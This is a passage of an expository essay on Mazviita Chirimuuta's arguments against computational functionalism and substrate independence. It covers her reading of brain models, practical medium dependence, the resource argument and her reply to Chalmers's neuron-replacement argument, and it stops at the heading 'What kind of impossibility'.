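# Mazviita Chirimuuta on computational functionalism, substrate independence and the biological brain

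## Functionalism and Chirimuuta's account of brain models

Computational functionalism is the view that the functions that make a mind are computations, so any system that runs the right ones has a mind and is conscious. If this is true, a mind does not require living brain tissue, and a suitably programmed machine could have one. Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who trained in visual neuroscience, rejects this view. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (MIT Press, 2024) won the 2025 Lakatos Award for philosophy of science (Haueis, *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*). Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, called it a landmark that gives a fresh take on old debates about computation and functionalism.

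Chirimuuta accepts that computational neuroscience has been successful. Since the 1940s scientists have modeled parts of the brain as devices that take inputs, perform mathematical operations on them and produce outputs, and these models predict a good deal. Many people conclude that the brain is a computer. Chirimuuta thinks the models are useful largely because they leave out most of the brain, and that nobody can infer from such a model what a mind requires.

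### From functionalism to medium independence

Functionalism defines a mental state by what it does (its causes, its effects and its links to other states), not by what it is made of. Similarly, part of a cash register is the running total because every price the cashier enters changes it and it determines the sum on the receipt. Pain, for a functionalist, is the state that injury tends to cause and that in turn causes wincing, distress and a wish for it to stop.

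Functionalism alone doesn't specify what sort of job a mental state has. According to computational functionalism, these jobs are computations, just as the running total's job is addition.

Multiple realizability is the claim that the same kind of mental state can occur in physically very different systems, just as old cash registers kept the total in gears and newer ones keep it in transistors. Philosophers have argued that if pain can occur in a human, an octopus and perhaps a robot, whose insides have little in common, then pain cannot be identical with any particular kind of brain process. Polger and Shapiro (2023) set out this argument in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* in order to dispute it.

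Medium independence, which many writers call substrate independence, is a stronger property than multiple realizability. The register's cash drawer is also multiply realizable, since it can be wooden or steel, but it has to hold coins, which rules out most materials. By contrast, any material with enough distinguishable states can keep the running total, because addition concerns only which state follows which.

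Functionalism by itself, then, allows that only one material could do the job of a pain. If that job is a computation, however, it is medium independent and therefore multiply realizable. The functionalist argument for substrate independence thus depends on the claim that the functions which make a mind are computations, and Chirimuuta attacks this claim.

The word "abstract" is ambiguous here. Williams, in *Two senses of medium independence*, distinguishes descriptions that omit physical detail from descriptions of abstract objects, such as a mathematical function. A road map omits the trees, but nobody infers from this that the country has none or could do without them. Much of Chirimuuta's case is that people who work with computational models make this kind of inference, and come to believe that the thing described doesn't need the biology because the description omits it.

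### How modelers simplify the neuron

An experimenter could manipulate thousands of things in a single neuron, including ion channels on different stretches of membrane, many kinds of receptor, and proteins whose genes can be altered. A small population of neurons has ten or a hundred times as many. Nobody can test each factor's contribution one at a time, and better instruments make the problem worse. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac wrote in 2017 that every technical advance opens a Pandora's box of hidden variables and mechanisms.

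Computational neuroscientists get around this by deciding in advance what a neuron is for. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts pioneered this approach in 1943 with a hypothetical neuron whose output is a logical function of its inputs. In the textbook picture that grew out of their work, the neuron receives inputs at its dendrites, calculates a function of them, and sends the result down its axon as a number of electrical spikes. The rest of the cell's biology counts as background support, along with the glial cells, the blood vessels and the brain's immune system.

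At a fairly high level of abstraction, for example, a modeler can use total excitation minus total inhibition to predict whether a neuron's firing rate will rise or fall. The modeler chooses to leave out which neurotransmitters are at work, which receptors receive them, and where on the cell each synapse sits. Chirimuuta insists that these details affect the neuron's behavior in ways the single quantity does not fully capture. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, had already warned that leaving the nerve cell's other functions out of a description does not show that they are inessential.

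Modelers can also start with a task, work out what computations would accomplish it, build an artificial system that performs the task, and then look in the brain for activity that resembles the model's. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, Chirimuuta describes recent work of this kind on object recognition, in which researchers train an artificial neural network to label images and then compare its nodes with neurons in the visual cortex.

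Both procedures rest on an analogy. Chirimuuta argues in *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models* that comparing the brain with a well-understood machine entitles a modeler to focus on what the two share and disregard the rest. She regards this as good scientific practice, perhaps even indispensable, because an investigator with no idea of what a neural circuit does could not tell the relevant causes from the irrelevant ones. But she objects to what people infer afterwards.

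### The edge detector

Her main example is a 1981 model by David Marr, whose work in the 1970s shaped the computational study of vision, and his colleague Shimon Ullman. They modeled cells in the cat's retina, and in the relay station between the retina and the cortex, as computing a function called the Laplacian of Gaussian.

The function works on an image in two steps. The Gaussian step blurs the image slightly by replacing the brightness at each point with a weighted average of the brightness around it, which removes fine specks. The Laplacian step then compares each point of the blurred image with its immediate surroundings. The result is zero where the brightness is even or changes at a steady rate. Across an edge, the result is positive on one side and negative on the other, and the place where it crosses zero marks the edge. In symbols, the output is ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the image,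 G is the bell-shaped blur, ∗ means applying the blur at every point, and ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions.

The comparison with the cells is natural because each cell contrasts a small spot with its surroundings. Some cells fire more when light falls on the spot and less when it falls on the ring around it; others do the opposite. Marr tentatively proposed that the cells with excitatory centers carry the function's positive values and those with inhibitory centers carry the negative ones.

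But the function has a symmetry that the cells lack. It is linear, so swapping light and dark in the image changes only the sign of the output, and the model responds exactly as strongly to a dark edge as to a light one. Marr and Ullman compared the model with recordings from experiments that other physiologists had published in 1965 and 1973. In those recordings, the cells respond more strongly to a light edge on a gray background than to a dark one. Their response also depends on whether a bar is entering or leaving the patch of the visual field that the cell responds to. Marr left this asymmetry out of the model, in effect treating it as noise. Chirimuuta says another scientist would have been equally justified in treating it as signal and finding mathematics to capture it.

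The example shows that Marr's function depended on a judgment about what to ignore, as well as on the data. It does not show that the cells compute nothing. A scientist who included the asymmetry would get a different function, and a believer in neural computation could reply that this function is closer to what the cells really compute.

### Two readings of a successful model

Chirimuuta uses "the literal interpretation" for the view that when a computational model is mature and predicts the data well, the brain itself performs the computation in the model. She estimates that most neuroscientists hold this view, if "computer" is defined broadly enough. When neuroscientists object that the brain is not a computer, they usually mean that it is not a digital, serial computer.

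She links the literal interpretation to what she calls formal realism, the doctrine that the mathematical structure in a good model exists in the brain independently of anyone's research. Chirimuuta (2022) describes the formal realist as treating scientific representations, at their best, as "a clear-view window onto mind-independent nature." She rejects this doctrine in favor of her own formal idealism. In her view, the pattern that a model shares with the neurons is an "ideal pattern," which depends partly on the brain and partly on the scientists who chose the stimuli, averaged the recordings and decided what counted as noise. She thinks nobody can fully remove the scientists' contribution from the pattern, though she does not think they make it up.

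On the analogical interpretation, the brain is like the model in some respects, which may depend on researchers' methods and interests. Chirimuuta does not use "analogy" to mean shared structure. If the brain and the model shared a computational structure, then on many accounts of computation the brain would be computing, and her interpretation would be no different from the literal one. She compares the literal interpreter to someone who picks every leaf off a tree and declares that only the trunk and branches are essential to it. A drawing of the bare tree may serve many of a botanist's purposes, even though trees need leaves.

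The literal interpretation introduces multiple realizability. Formal realism does not entail it, since some forms might exist in only one kind of matter, but different kinds of system can perform the same computation. A mechanical calculator, an electronic one and a person can all multiply 653 by 10. If a computation gives a brain its cognitive capacities, anything else that performs that computation should have the same capacities.

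That inference assumes both that the brain computes the function in the model and that computing it is *essential* to the capacity the model explains. Chirimuuta builds both premises into the literal interpretation, but someone could accept the first without the second. They could hold that cells in the cat's retina literally compute something close to a Laplacian of Gaussian and still think that seeing requires much more than this computation. They would then interpret the model literally but have no reason to believe that sight is medium independent.

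The analogical interpretation removes one reason for thinking that minds can exist in other materials, but it does not show that they cannot. Chirimuuta writes that researchers may reasonably ignore the difference between neurons and circuits in the edge-detection investigation, but that this does not justify ignoring it for other capacities (she mainly has consciousness in mind).

### Her reasons for preferring analogy

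Anyone who takes the models literally must explain what makes a physical system implement one computation rather than another. Schweizer states the simplest account, which comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam: a physical system performs a computation if its physical states can stand for the computation's states, with the physical changes mirroring the steps. This account is far too permissive. If a cup of tea cools through four temperatures, and each is paired in order with a state of some four-step program, the tea counts as having run the program. Putnam and John Searle used similar reasoning to argue that almost every physical system implements every finite computation, in which case computing would not distinguish brains from most other physical systems.

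Later theories try to exclude the tea by requiring, for instance, that the system would also have gone through the right states if its input had been different, or that computing be one of the system's functions. Ritchie and Piccinini (2018), in *Computational implementation*, review these proposals and judge them by how well they avoid the conclusion that everything computes. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that even the stricter theories allow a single system to implement several different complex computations at once. If a brain did that, a functionalist would have to say which of the computations gave it a mind.

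Chirimuuta can avoid the dispute over implementation, since a person who says only that it is useful to model the brain *as if* it were computing needs no theory of implementation. This is an advantage, though a smaller one than it looks. She grants that factory-made computers compute, and holds that we know this without any theory. If so, the lack of an agreed theory cannot be what stops us from saying that brains compute, and the reason must be something about brains in particular.

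She also cites the disputed evidence for multiple realization. If the literal interpretation is right, we should find the same cognitive process in very different physical systems, but Polger and Shapiro argued at length in 2016 that evidence for such cases is lacking. Part of the dispute is over which cases count. Any two human brains differ in countless details, but the functionalist needs cases in which the physical differences are deep and the psychology is still the same. Chirimuuta acknowledges that other philosophers, such as Kenneth Aizawa, read the evidence differently, and she does not claim that it refutes the literal interpretation. She treats the disputed evidence as a reason to develop a view that does not depend on the dispute's outcome.

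Her comparison with nuclear physics supports her case better. Physicists have long modeled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid, and the model makes good predictions, but other models that don't treat the nucleus as a liquid also succeed. A physicist can say that the nucleus is like a drop in some respects without drawing conclusions about the nature of liquidity. The comparison answers an argument for the literal view, that computational models could not simplify the brain so usefully unless they captured its real structure. It shows that models can be useful even when they represent their targets in ways that scientists know to be false. To explain why neuroscience is treated differently, Chirimuuta draws on Georges Canguilhem, the French philosopher of biology, who noticed in 1963 that biologists overinterpret their models in a way physicists do not. A machine that imitates an organism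 raises the hope of explaining life in purely physical terms, which makes it attractive to believe that the organism is such a machine.

### Objections

Mark Sprevak, a philosopher of computation, accepts that computational models simplify the brain but denies that this makes them mere analogies. In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, he notes that we say a pocket calculator computes addition, although addition is defined for every pair of numbers and the calculator handles only those that fit on its display. The description is an idealization, but the calculator still literally computes. In his second example, a programmer writes a readable sequence of steps, and a compiler reorders and rewrites them to suit the hardware, often beyond recognition. Programmers still describe the machine as running the readable version, and nobody treats that description as an analogy.

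Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, observes that no physical computer can compute Marr's function, the Laplacian of Gaussian, in the strict mathematical sense, because the Gaussian extends to infinity and the definition calls for real numbers of unlimited precision. Computers only approximate it, but if a laptop that does so still counts as literally computing the function, then the function's imperfect fit with a cat's neurons is not evidence against the neurons literally computing it. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, defends the literal reading of the edge-detection model on similar grounds. She says the model idealizes but still aims to describe the causal organization that enables the organism to detect edges.

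Chirimuuta concedes to Sprevak that a system described in idealized terms may still be computing. But she replies that engineers build calculators so that the causes inside them match the formalism closely enough to be useful. With a brain, she asks, "what makes us think that evolution has operated like a computer engineer?" Sprevak answers that survival poses fairly well-defined computational problems, and that natural selection could have tuned brains to solve them. Mohan Matthen, another philosopher who joined the exchange, adds that the absence of a designer removes only one way of fixing what a brain's states stand for, so something else may still fix it.

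In her final answer in that exchange, she limits the argument to digital computers, which engineers design so that software can be treated separately from hardware. In living things, she says, structure and function tend to depend heavily on each other, so a model that captures a few functional relations should reproduce a brain no better than a weather simulation reproduces a storm. She allows that analog computers, in which structure and function are more closely connected, might resemble brains much more. This makes it hard to maintain that simplification alone supports the analogical reading. The argument also needs the empirical premise that structure and function cannot be separated in the brain as they can in a digital computer.

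Two commentaries in a 2026 symposium in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* challenge other parts of the account. The philosopher Zoe Drayson defends scientific realism, the view that good scientific theories give us knowledge of a world independent of our minds. Chirimuuta had argued that the brain is too complex and irregular for simple models to be true of it, and that knowledge of the brain comes from interventions with practical goals. According to Haueis, Drayson answers that a realist "can accommodate highly convoluted theories and irregular models" as long as they give us knowledge of a mind-independent world. She thinks practical goals may well explain how scientists arrive at a claim, but that this is separate from whether the claim is justified.

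Chirimuuta thinks critics of this kind hold science to the wrong standard. *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* traces the worry that simplified models must be false or deficient to a common form of realism, on which the best theories of a mature science represent things accurately. She can also say that scientists' interests affect the content of a claim as well as how they reach it. In Marr's case, a judgment about relevance helped settle which pattern the model describes. Drayson still seems to have the stronger argument on one point. Chirimuuta's criticism of Marr relies on the cells responding more strongly to light edges than to dark ones, and she needs that to be a fact about the cells. If scientists can know it, they can know at least some patterns in the brain that do not depend on their choices, and the realist needs little more than that as a starting point.

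In *Computationalism, implementation, and the literal interpretation of computational models in neuroscience* (2026), Danielle Williams challenges the link between taking models literally and believing that the brain computes. She argues that Chirimuuta conflates theses that a computationalist can hold separately. Williams herself claims only that part of cognition is computation. As Haueis summarizes the argument, on some accounts cognitive systems compute even though the brain does not literally implement the descriptions in scientists' models, so the implementation problem does not arise in the form Chirimuuta gives it. One can also accept multiple realizability and still deny that present AI systems realize cognition in any strong sense.

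If Williams is right, Chirimuuta has not refuted computationalism, but this weakens her position on substrate independence less than it might seem. Even if part of cognition is computation, the rest may depend on living tissue. To conclude from Williams's view that a mind could run on other hardware, a functionalist would also have to assume that the computational part is sufficient for a mind, which Chirimuuta doubts.

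Carrie Figdor, a philosopher who does not favor substrate independence, asks why simplification should imply that a model is badly wrong. In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, she points out that a tourist map leaves out nearly everything about a town but still gets the layout of the landmarks right. Chirimuuta replies that there is good evidence that artificial neural networks differ greatly from the brain in features known to matter for cognition. The nodes of a network are points with no anatomy, learning in the brain involves many processes besides strengthening and weakening connections, and the networks leave out the biochemistry of neurotransmitters. Figdor asks which of these omissions matter for consciousness and understanding, and why. She does not think that pointing to the brain's complexity answers this question.

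## Why brain processes may depend on living tissue

One way to approach Figdor's question about which omissions matter is to ask what it would take to put the missing biology back into a working copy of the brain. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), Chirimuuta argues that this would require too many resources to be practical for any copy without living cells. She must first address a dispute about what medium independence means.

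### Two notions of medium independence

Morse code is medium independent, like the running total in a cash register. A sailor can flash a letter with a lamp or write it in dots and dashes, because the code depends only on the difference between short and long signals.

The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term "medium independence" in 1985 to describe formal systems such as chess, in which rules govern how tokens may be arranged and changed. Williams recounts Haugeland's story of a chess game played from two penthouses, with thirty-two radio-controlled helicopters as pieces and sixty-four rooftops as squares. The game would still be chess, whereas nobody could play billiards with helicopters. Haugeland suggested that brain cells and electronic circuits might likewise be two media for the same formal system.

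Gualtiero Piccinini's account of physical computation starts from the physical machine instead. Maley (2023) explains in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that, on this account, a mechanism computes if its function is to process "vehicles," such as voltages, by a rule sensitive only to certain differences between them. A pocket calculator responds to whether a voltage is high or low, and the rest of the circuit's physics does not matter to the sum. Piccinini's notion thus applies to a physical object described with most of its details left out, whereas Haugeland's applies to a mathematical object.

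Piccinini thinks brains have vehicles of this kind. Neurons' electrical spikes look much the same whether light, sound or touch triggers them, and a silicon circuit could reproduce their rate and timing. He and his co-author Neal Anderson also cite artificial neural networks, which they think compute similarly enough to the brain to help explain how it computes.

Chirimuuta replies that this argument conflates the two senses of abstraction that Williams distinguishes. A neural network model omits most of the brain, and its existence is not evidence that the brain implements a formal system. People who overlook the difference assume that the brain implements one and conclude that its processes could run in another medium, since formal systems are medium independent by definition. That conclusion is justified for digital computers, which engineers invented to implement formal systems, but not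 for brains.

Maley raises a related objection to Piccinini's account. The engineers who design a calculator decide which voltages count as a 1, but nobody has made such a decision for neurons. Even a lawn sprinkler follows a rule in Piccinini's broad sense, since its water pressure and nozzle position determine its spray. Maley argues that the account either counts too many things as computing or includes brains only by assuming that they compute.

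In 2025 the philosopher Zoe Drayson, who also defends scientific realism against Chirimuuta, defended the medium independence of computation. She accepts that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information. But she argues that computing means implementing a formal system, and that formal systems do not inherently depend on any physical property, so computation in neurons is as medium independent as computation in electronics. Chirimuuta replies that she understood this definition and rejects it. She agrees with Maley that analog computation, which uses physical quantities such as the rotation of a disc to represent numbers, depends on its medium.

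Drayson's definition is reasonable, but accepting it does little to support substrate independence. If computation is medium independent by definition, a process that depends on the shape of a particular molecule is to that extent not a computation. The functionalist would have to show that no such process is essential to a mind. A 2026 conference abstract, *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, points out that nobody has yet shown that neurotransmitters are not among the brain's vehicles of computation. Neuroscientists' talk of computation does not settle the matter because, as Polger and Shapiro note, they often use the word for whatever internal processes explain cognition.

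### Practical medium dependence

Chirimuuta thinks the dispute over definitions is a dead end. Even if the brain does implement a formal system, she argues, nobody is going to run that system on other hardware if doing so needs a data center as big as Asia. She therefore asks what people could actually build. In her terms, what a system does is *practically* medium independent if and only if it meets two conditions:

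1. There is a formal description of the system that people can feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material.
2. That description is rich enough to account for all the capacities that scientists have observed in the system.

Chirimuuta calls a system practically medium dependent if it is not feasible to copy its relevant capacities in a fundamentally different material. She counts inorganic materials, non-living organic materials and living cells as fundamentally different. "Feasible" means possible under the laws of nature and within a reasonable estimate of human resources, without speculation about unrealistic new technology. For the brain, she counts only cognitive capacities, so a copy would not have to maintain cell membranes.

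The same description has to meet both conditions, although a sparse one meets the first more easily and a detailed one the second. Chirimuuta thinks that existing digital computers and most analog ones meet both. In an analog machine that calculates integrals, for instance, a rigid plastic disc could replace the metal one. But a computation can be medium independent in principle and still need particular hardware in practice. For example, nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word.

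Current artificial neural networks meet the first condition, since they run on silicon chips, but not the second. At best they approximate the brain's electrical signaling, and without its chemistry they learn at very different rates from animals.

Simulating the brain's molecules as well as its spikes might meet the second condition but not the first. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes massive computing resources. *Is the mind a program?* estimates that a classical computer on Earth could simulate a brain only at a level well above molecules and biophysics.

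That leaves descriptions in between, and the argument depends on how much chemistry an adequate one would need. Cao gives evidence that it would need a lot. Nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue without a synapse, carries signals from blood vessels to nerve fibers. Astrocytes, a kind of glial cell, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control the startle response. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Cao therefore describes the brain's metabolic and informational processes as "inextricably intertwined." Chirimuuta adds that every neuron has a suite of chemical sensors, and she sees no efficient way to reproduce them without the original chemistry.

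Cao is a functionalist, and jokingly calls herself a "chauvinistic" one, but she thinks mental states do such intricate things that few materials could do them. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific capacities under restricted conditions, where fewer properties matter. Her evidence therefore counts mainly against copying a whole mind. A functionalist could also reply that an engineer might replace a diffusing gas with a broadcast electrical signal that reaches the same cells after the same delay. Whether anyone could do this for thousands of interacting molecules at once is a question of feasibility, which is why Chirimuuta includes feasibility in her definition.

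Because practical medium dependence depends on what engineers can build, a brain could be practically medium dependent today and no longer be so in a century, without itself changing. Chirimuuta acknowledges that such judgments are unstable, but considers it unhelpful to appeal to science fiction. She also grants that today's deep learning systems are arguably practically medium dependent, because they can feasibly run only on specialized chips. If so, the property is not unique to living things, and having it does not indicate that a system's material matters to whether it has a mind.

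The second condition is also very demanding. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that functional similarity comes in degrees. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy than in the brain, the copy is slightly different, and he doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in other hardware makes sense. He uses this point against substrate independence, but a functionalist can also use it to argue that a copy might lack some human capacities and still be similar enough to have a mind.

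### The resource argument

Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model of the brain can omit. She argues from evolution that sparse models are unlikely to be adequate. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A signaling system conveys more information for the same energy and material if it exploits the particular physical properties of its medium.
2. The more it exploits those properties, the harder it is to reproduce what it does in a different medium.
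3. Nervous systems evolved under tight limits on energy and materials.
4. So brains probably exploit many particular properties of living cells.
5. So brains are probably practically medium dependent.

She illustrates the first premise with a forearm used for signaling. If the arm has only two permitted positions, each signal carries 1 bit. If it can instead point at *n* angles that the receiver can tell apart, and the sender uses them equally often, each signal carries log₂ *n* bits. With 16 angles, one arm would carry 4 bits, as many as four two-position arms. Noise reduces this gain. If the arm shakes so much that the receiver can distinguish only 4 angles, each signal carries 2 bits. Real machines involve the same trade-off. Chirimuuta cites a 1998 comparison by Rahul Sarpeshkar, who showed that analog computing can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components than digital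 computing, but with a worse signal-to-noise ratio.

The arm example supports the first premise better than the second, because a clock hand can point at the same 16 angles, so a code that makes fuller use of the arm is still easy to move to something else. In a 2024 commentary, Chirimuuta gives an example that fits the second premise better, in which the positions of sheep on a hillside carry messages. Electric fences would cost money but could force the sheep along set paths, and the code would then work with any objects that can occupy a path. If the sender and receiver instead learn to read the movements of free-roaming sheep, the code is cheaper and richer, but it would not work if goats replaced the sheep.

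Makers of digital computers spend resources to keep irrelevant physical properties from interfering with relevant ones. A laptop, for example, needs a fan partly because heat must not disturb the voltages that stand for 0 and 1. Chirimuuta sees no reason to expect such a separation in brains, where evolution could reuse a cell's existing chemical pathways for signaling.

The third premise is the most secure, since the brain accounts for about 20% of the body's energy use at rest. The comparison with computers is weaker. Chirimuuta quotes a 2025 paper by Sharna Jamadar and colleagues, who say that the brain runs on about 17 watts and that a large computing cluster, at about 2 megawatts, uses "up to six orders of magnitude more power." But those figures give a ratio of about 118,000, or five orders of magnitude.

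The gap is enormous either way, but the brain and the cluster do different tasks, so the ratio does not measure what a computer would need to do a brain's work. It also does not show how much of the gap comes from living tissue. Anderson and Piccinini point out that neuromorphic prototypes, which are nonliving devices that imitate some features of nervous systems, already recognize images much more efficiently than conventional digital processors.

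Some of the brain's signals also seem fairly portable. Chirimuuta cites the neuroscientists Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signaling in the brain uses local chemical reactions, which need few resources, while spikes, which need more, carry precisely timed messages over long distances. Brains evidently use a standardized signal where it is useful, even though it needs more resources. The resource argument therefore makes it likely that much of the brain's activity depends on its medium, but it cannot show that every process essential to a mind does.

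### Portability, noise and cost

Anderson and Piccinini object that Chirimuuta treats medium independence as a feature of digital computing, when it belongs to all computation. Engineers can also build analog integrators from different materials, for example. The speed, heat and energy use of any physical implementation depend on its medium, but Anderson and Piccinini deny that this makes the computation itself depend on the medium. Evolution may have found a very efficient way to perform a computation that other materials could perform less efficiently.

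This is a good objection to the claim that neural signaling is medium dependent in principle, but not to the weaker claim Chirimuuta makes in 2026, that no other material could feasibly do the job. Anderson and Piccinini also do not believe that a digital simulation of a brain would be conscious, since they think consciousness has aspects that are not computational. A computational functionalist could deny that digital machines can be conscious for a different reason, which is that the necessary computation might have to be analog or hybrid, as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes.

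A separate difficulty is that molecules jostle at random, so a brain whose thoughts depended on the exact position of each one would be far too unreliable. The brain must therefore be insensitive to much fine detail, and a model can safely omit any detail that doesn't affect how the brain works. Chirimuuta once made a similar point, in a 2018 review that Cao quotes. She wrote that living things keep their functions steady through constant disturbance, so the patterns that matter may not show up in the finest-grained descriptions, much as a tornado's spiral persists while the air in it changes. She even allowed that the brain's functions could be multiply realized and still depend crucially on living material.

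She can reply that a brain's function may depend on which kinds of molecule it contains, even if it doesn't depend on where each one is. Tolerance to noise would then justify describing the chemistry more coarsely, but not leaving it out. That seems right, though only experiments can show how coarse the description could be. She herself cites a result that favors a simpler description. In 2018, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues modeled a circuit in the visual cortex at two levels of detail, and she describes the performance of the extremely simplified version as surprisingly good. However, this was only one circuit, and she requires a description that covers everything the brain can do.

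In the 2026 symposium on Chirimuuta's book, Zed Adams and Jake Browning distinguish two arguments that only biological systems have minds. As Haueis summarizes them, the "too messy" argument is that minds require biological complexity, and that processes such as chemical modulation are too entangled for a digital system to emulate. The "too neat" argument is that biological systems are far more energy efficient than the best computers. Adams and Browning ask which argument Chirimuuta endorses and whether the two are compatible.

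The resource argument suggests that the brain's messiness is partly a result of its efficiency, since a cell that uses the same molecules for metabolism and signaling saves energy but is harder to untangle. If the brain is too messy to emulate, a digital copy will be missing something, whereas if it is merely very efficient, the copy could be complete but use an enormous amount of electricity.

Even if a copy of a brain required vast resources, that would not show that it lacked a mind. A functionalist can agree that nobody will ever build a data center the size of Asia and still hold that it would be conscious if it ran the right computations. Chirimuuta could reply more strongly if a copy needed, say, a planet-sized computer using all the sun's energy for a billion years, because she counts anything with demands on that scale as nomologically impossible. But she has not calculated what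 a copy would need, and she leaves it to future work to determine whether the limit comes from current technology or from the need for resources on a cosmic scale.

### Human-like intelligence on digital hardware

Chirimuuta concludes from the brain's practical medium dependence that human-like artificial general intelligence on digital hardware is not feasible. She defines it as AI that achieves the integrated set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms in a digital medium. She argues that no description of the brain will be both detailed enough to capture those capacities and sparse enough to run on such hardware. She sees synthetic biology and artificial life as the only feasible path, but thinks overcoming the technical challenges is unrealistic for now.

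Her definition makes her conclusion narrower than it sounds. A digital system that matched people at every intellectual task by methods unlike the brain's would not be a counterexample, so the abilities of current AI cannot refute her conclusion. She allows that artificial neural networks may already have "an alien form of information processing" that people may wish to call cognition or intelligence. The resource argument gives no reason to think such a system could not be conscious, because it concerns the resources needed to copy a brain, and such a system would not be a copy.

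## Whether replacing neurons with electronics would preserve the mind

The best-known argument that an electronic copy of a brain would be conscious assumes that engineers can build electronic replacements for neurons, whatever the cost. It concerns what would happen to a person's experience if the engineers replaced the neurons one at a time. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described such a case in 1980. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed it into a detailed argument, first in his 1995 article *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* and then in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*.

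### The replacement argument

Chalmers starts from a system's functional organization, the abstract pattern of causal interaction among its parts. One specifies it by listing the components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on earlier states and on inputs, without saying what the components are made of. Two systems that share an organization and are in corresponding states are functional isomorphs. A brain has many organizations, depending on how finely one divides it, so Chalmers picks a level fine enough to determine how the person is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of whole neurons is probably fine enough.

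Suppose that a person's silicon isomorph has no experience at all. Engineers could get from the person to the isomorph in small steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job, using transducers to convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and the chip's results back again. When they replace the neuron next to it, the two chips can communicate directly, without transducers. The engineers continue, replacing glial cells too if those matter, until no living cells remain. Every chip does what its neuron did, so the person's behavior never changes.

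If the electronic isomorph had no experience, the experience would have to disappear at some point during the replacement. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules inside one, would eliminate a whole field of consciousness, and Chalmers says no known fundamental law has a jump like that. If it faded, someone halfway through would still have some experience. Chalmers imagines such a person, Joe, at a basketball game, exclaiming over the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their ability to tell things apart fades with it. Chalmers finds Joe so implausible that he concludes that the experience never fades and the isomorph is conscious.

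The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realizes that he is going blind but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that this realization would be a new belief, and that no part of the system could hold it, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle would hardly attribute it to the chips.

Chalmers uses a second version of the argument to try to show that the isomorph's experience would also be of the same kind as the original person's. Suppose silicon gave a person blue experiences where neurons gave red ones. Surgeons could install a silicon backup for a small part of the brain, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch would change the person's experience of an apple from red to blue and back, but the person would notice nothing, even while looking straight at the apple. Chalmers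 thinks this is even harder to believe than the case of Joe.

Susan Schneider presents a similar argument in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. She says the brain's organization could be drawn as a graph of the interactions between neurons, and calls the copy a "precise isomorph." Schneider herself thinks some machine designs might be conscious and others not, and she prefers to wait and see rather than predict conscious machines.

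### Chirimuuta's reply

In *The Brain Abstracted*, Chirimuuta attacks an earlier premise, that an electronic part could do what a neuron does, rather than trying to make Joe more believable. Chalmers knows that he needs this premise. In a later essay, *Mind Uploading* (2014), he calls the possibility of isomorphs "a substantive claim" and says it would fail for computer-based isomorphs if some neurons behaved in ways that no computation can simulate. Chirimuuta objects that a neuron's structure and function are not separable in the way the swap requires, and she makes no claim about uncomputable neurons.

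She first explains why the premise looks harmless. Philosophers know simple models, such as those that predict a visual cell's firing from the light falling on its patch of the visual field, and people sometimes present these as the whole of the cell's input-output behavior. Someone who takes such a model literally would think that a chip matching it lacked only the "gooey details" of the neuron's material. Chirimuuta sees no reason to expect a chip based on such a simplified model to do the neuron's job in a thinking brain.

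She then allows her opponents to stipulate an artificial neuron that reproduces everything the real one does, including barely detectable fluctuations in membrane voltage. She doubts that anything except a neuron could do this. She compares the problem to a story by Jorge Luis Borges in which the only map exact enough for an empire is as large as the empire. A perfect equivalent of a neuron, she says, would be "more like a duplicate than a model of the cell." She finds a precursor in John Haugeland, who wrote in 1981 about systems, such as a rat's metabolic network, for which a simulation that leaves out any structural detail might not preserve the function.

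Borges's story of a map the size of an empire shows that perfect accuracy leaves no room for simplification, but it doesn't require the map to be made of soil and rivers. To conclude that the equivalent of a neuron must be living tissue, Chirimuuta also needs the evidence that neurons depend on their particular chemistry.

Chirimuuta concedes that neuroscientists do not generally think every minute change in a cell's chemistry affects how the whole cell responds. She cites 2013 work by Timothy O'Leary and colleagues on neurons that maintain their performance while the makeup of their membranes changes. Neurons of the same type can have quite different amounts of each ion channel and still behave alike electrically. Computer models suggest that a cell could maintain its electrical behavior by adjusting its production of channels in response to its own activity. Chirimuuta still maintains that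 a working equivalent of a neuron would have to be very unlike the electronics in Chalmers's and Schneider's scenarios.

The concession weakens her argument more than she admits. If two neurons with different membranes can do the same job, a replacement need not match every voltage, so the impossibility of a perfect match no longer settles the question. Her best remaining evidence is that the known equivalents are all living cells, which stay equivalent by continually rebuilding themselves. That suggests a replacement would need to regulate itself, though it doesn't show that only living things can.

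### What kind of impossibility

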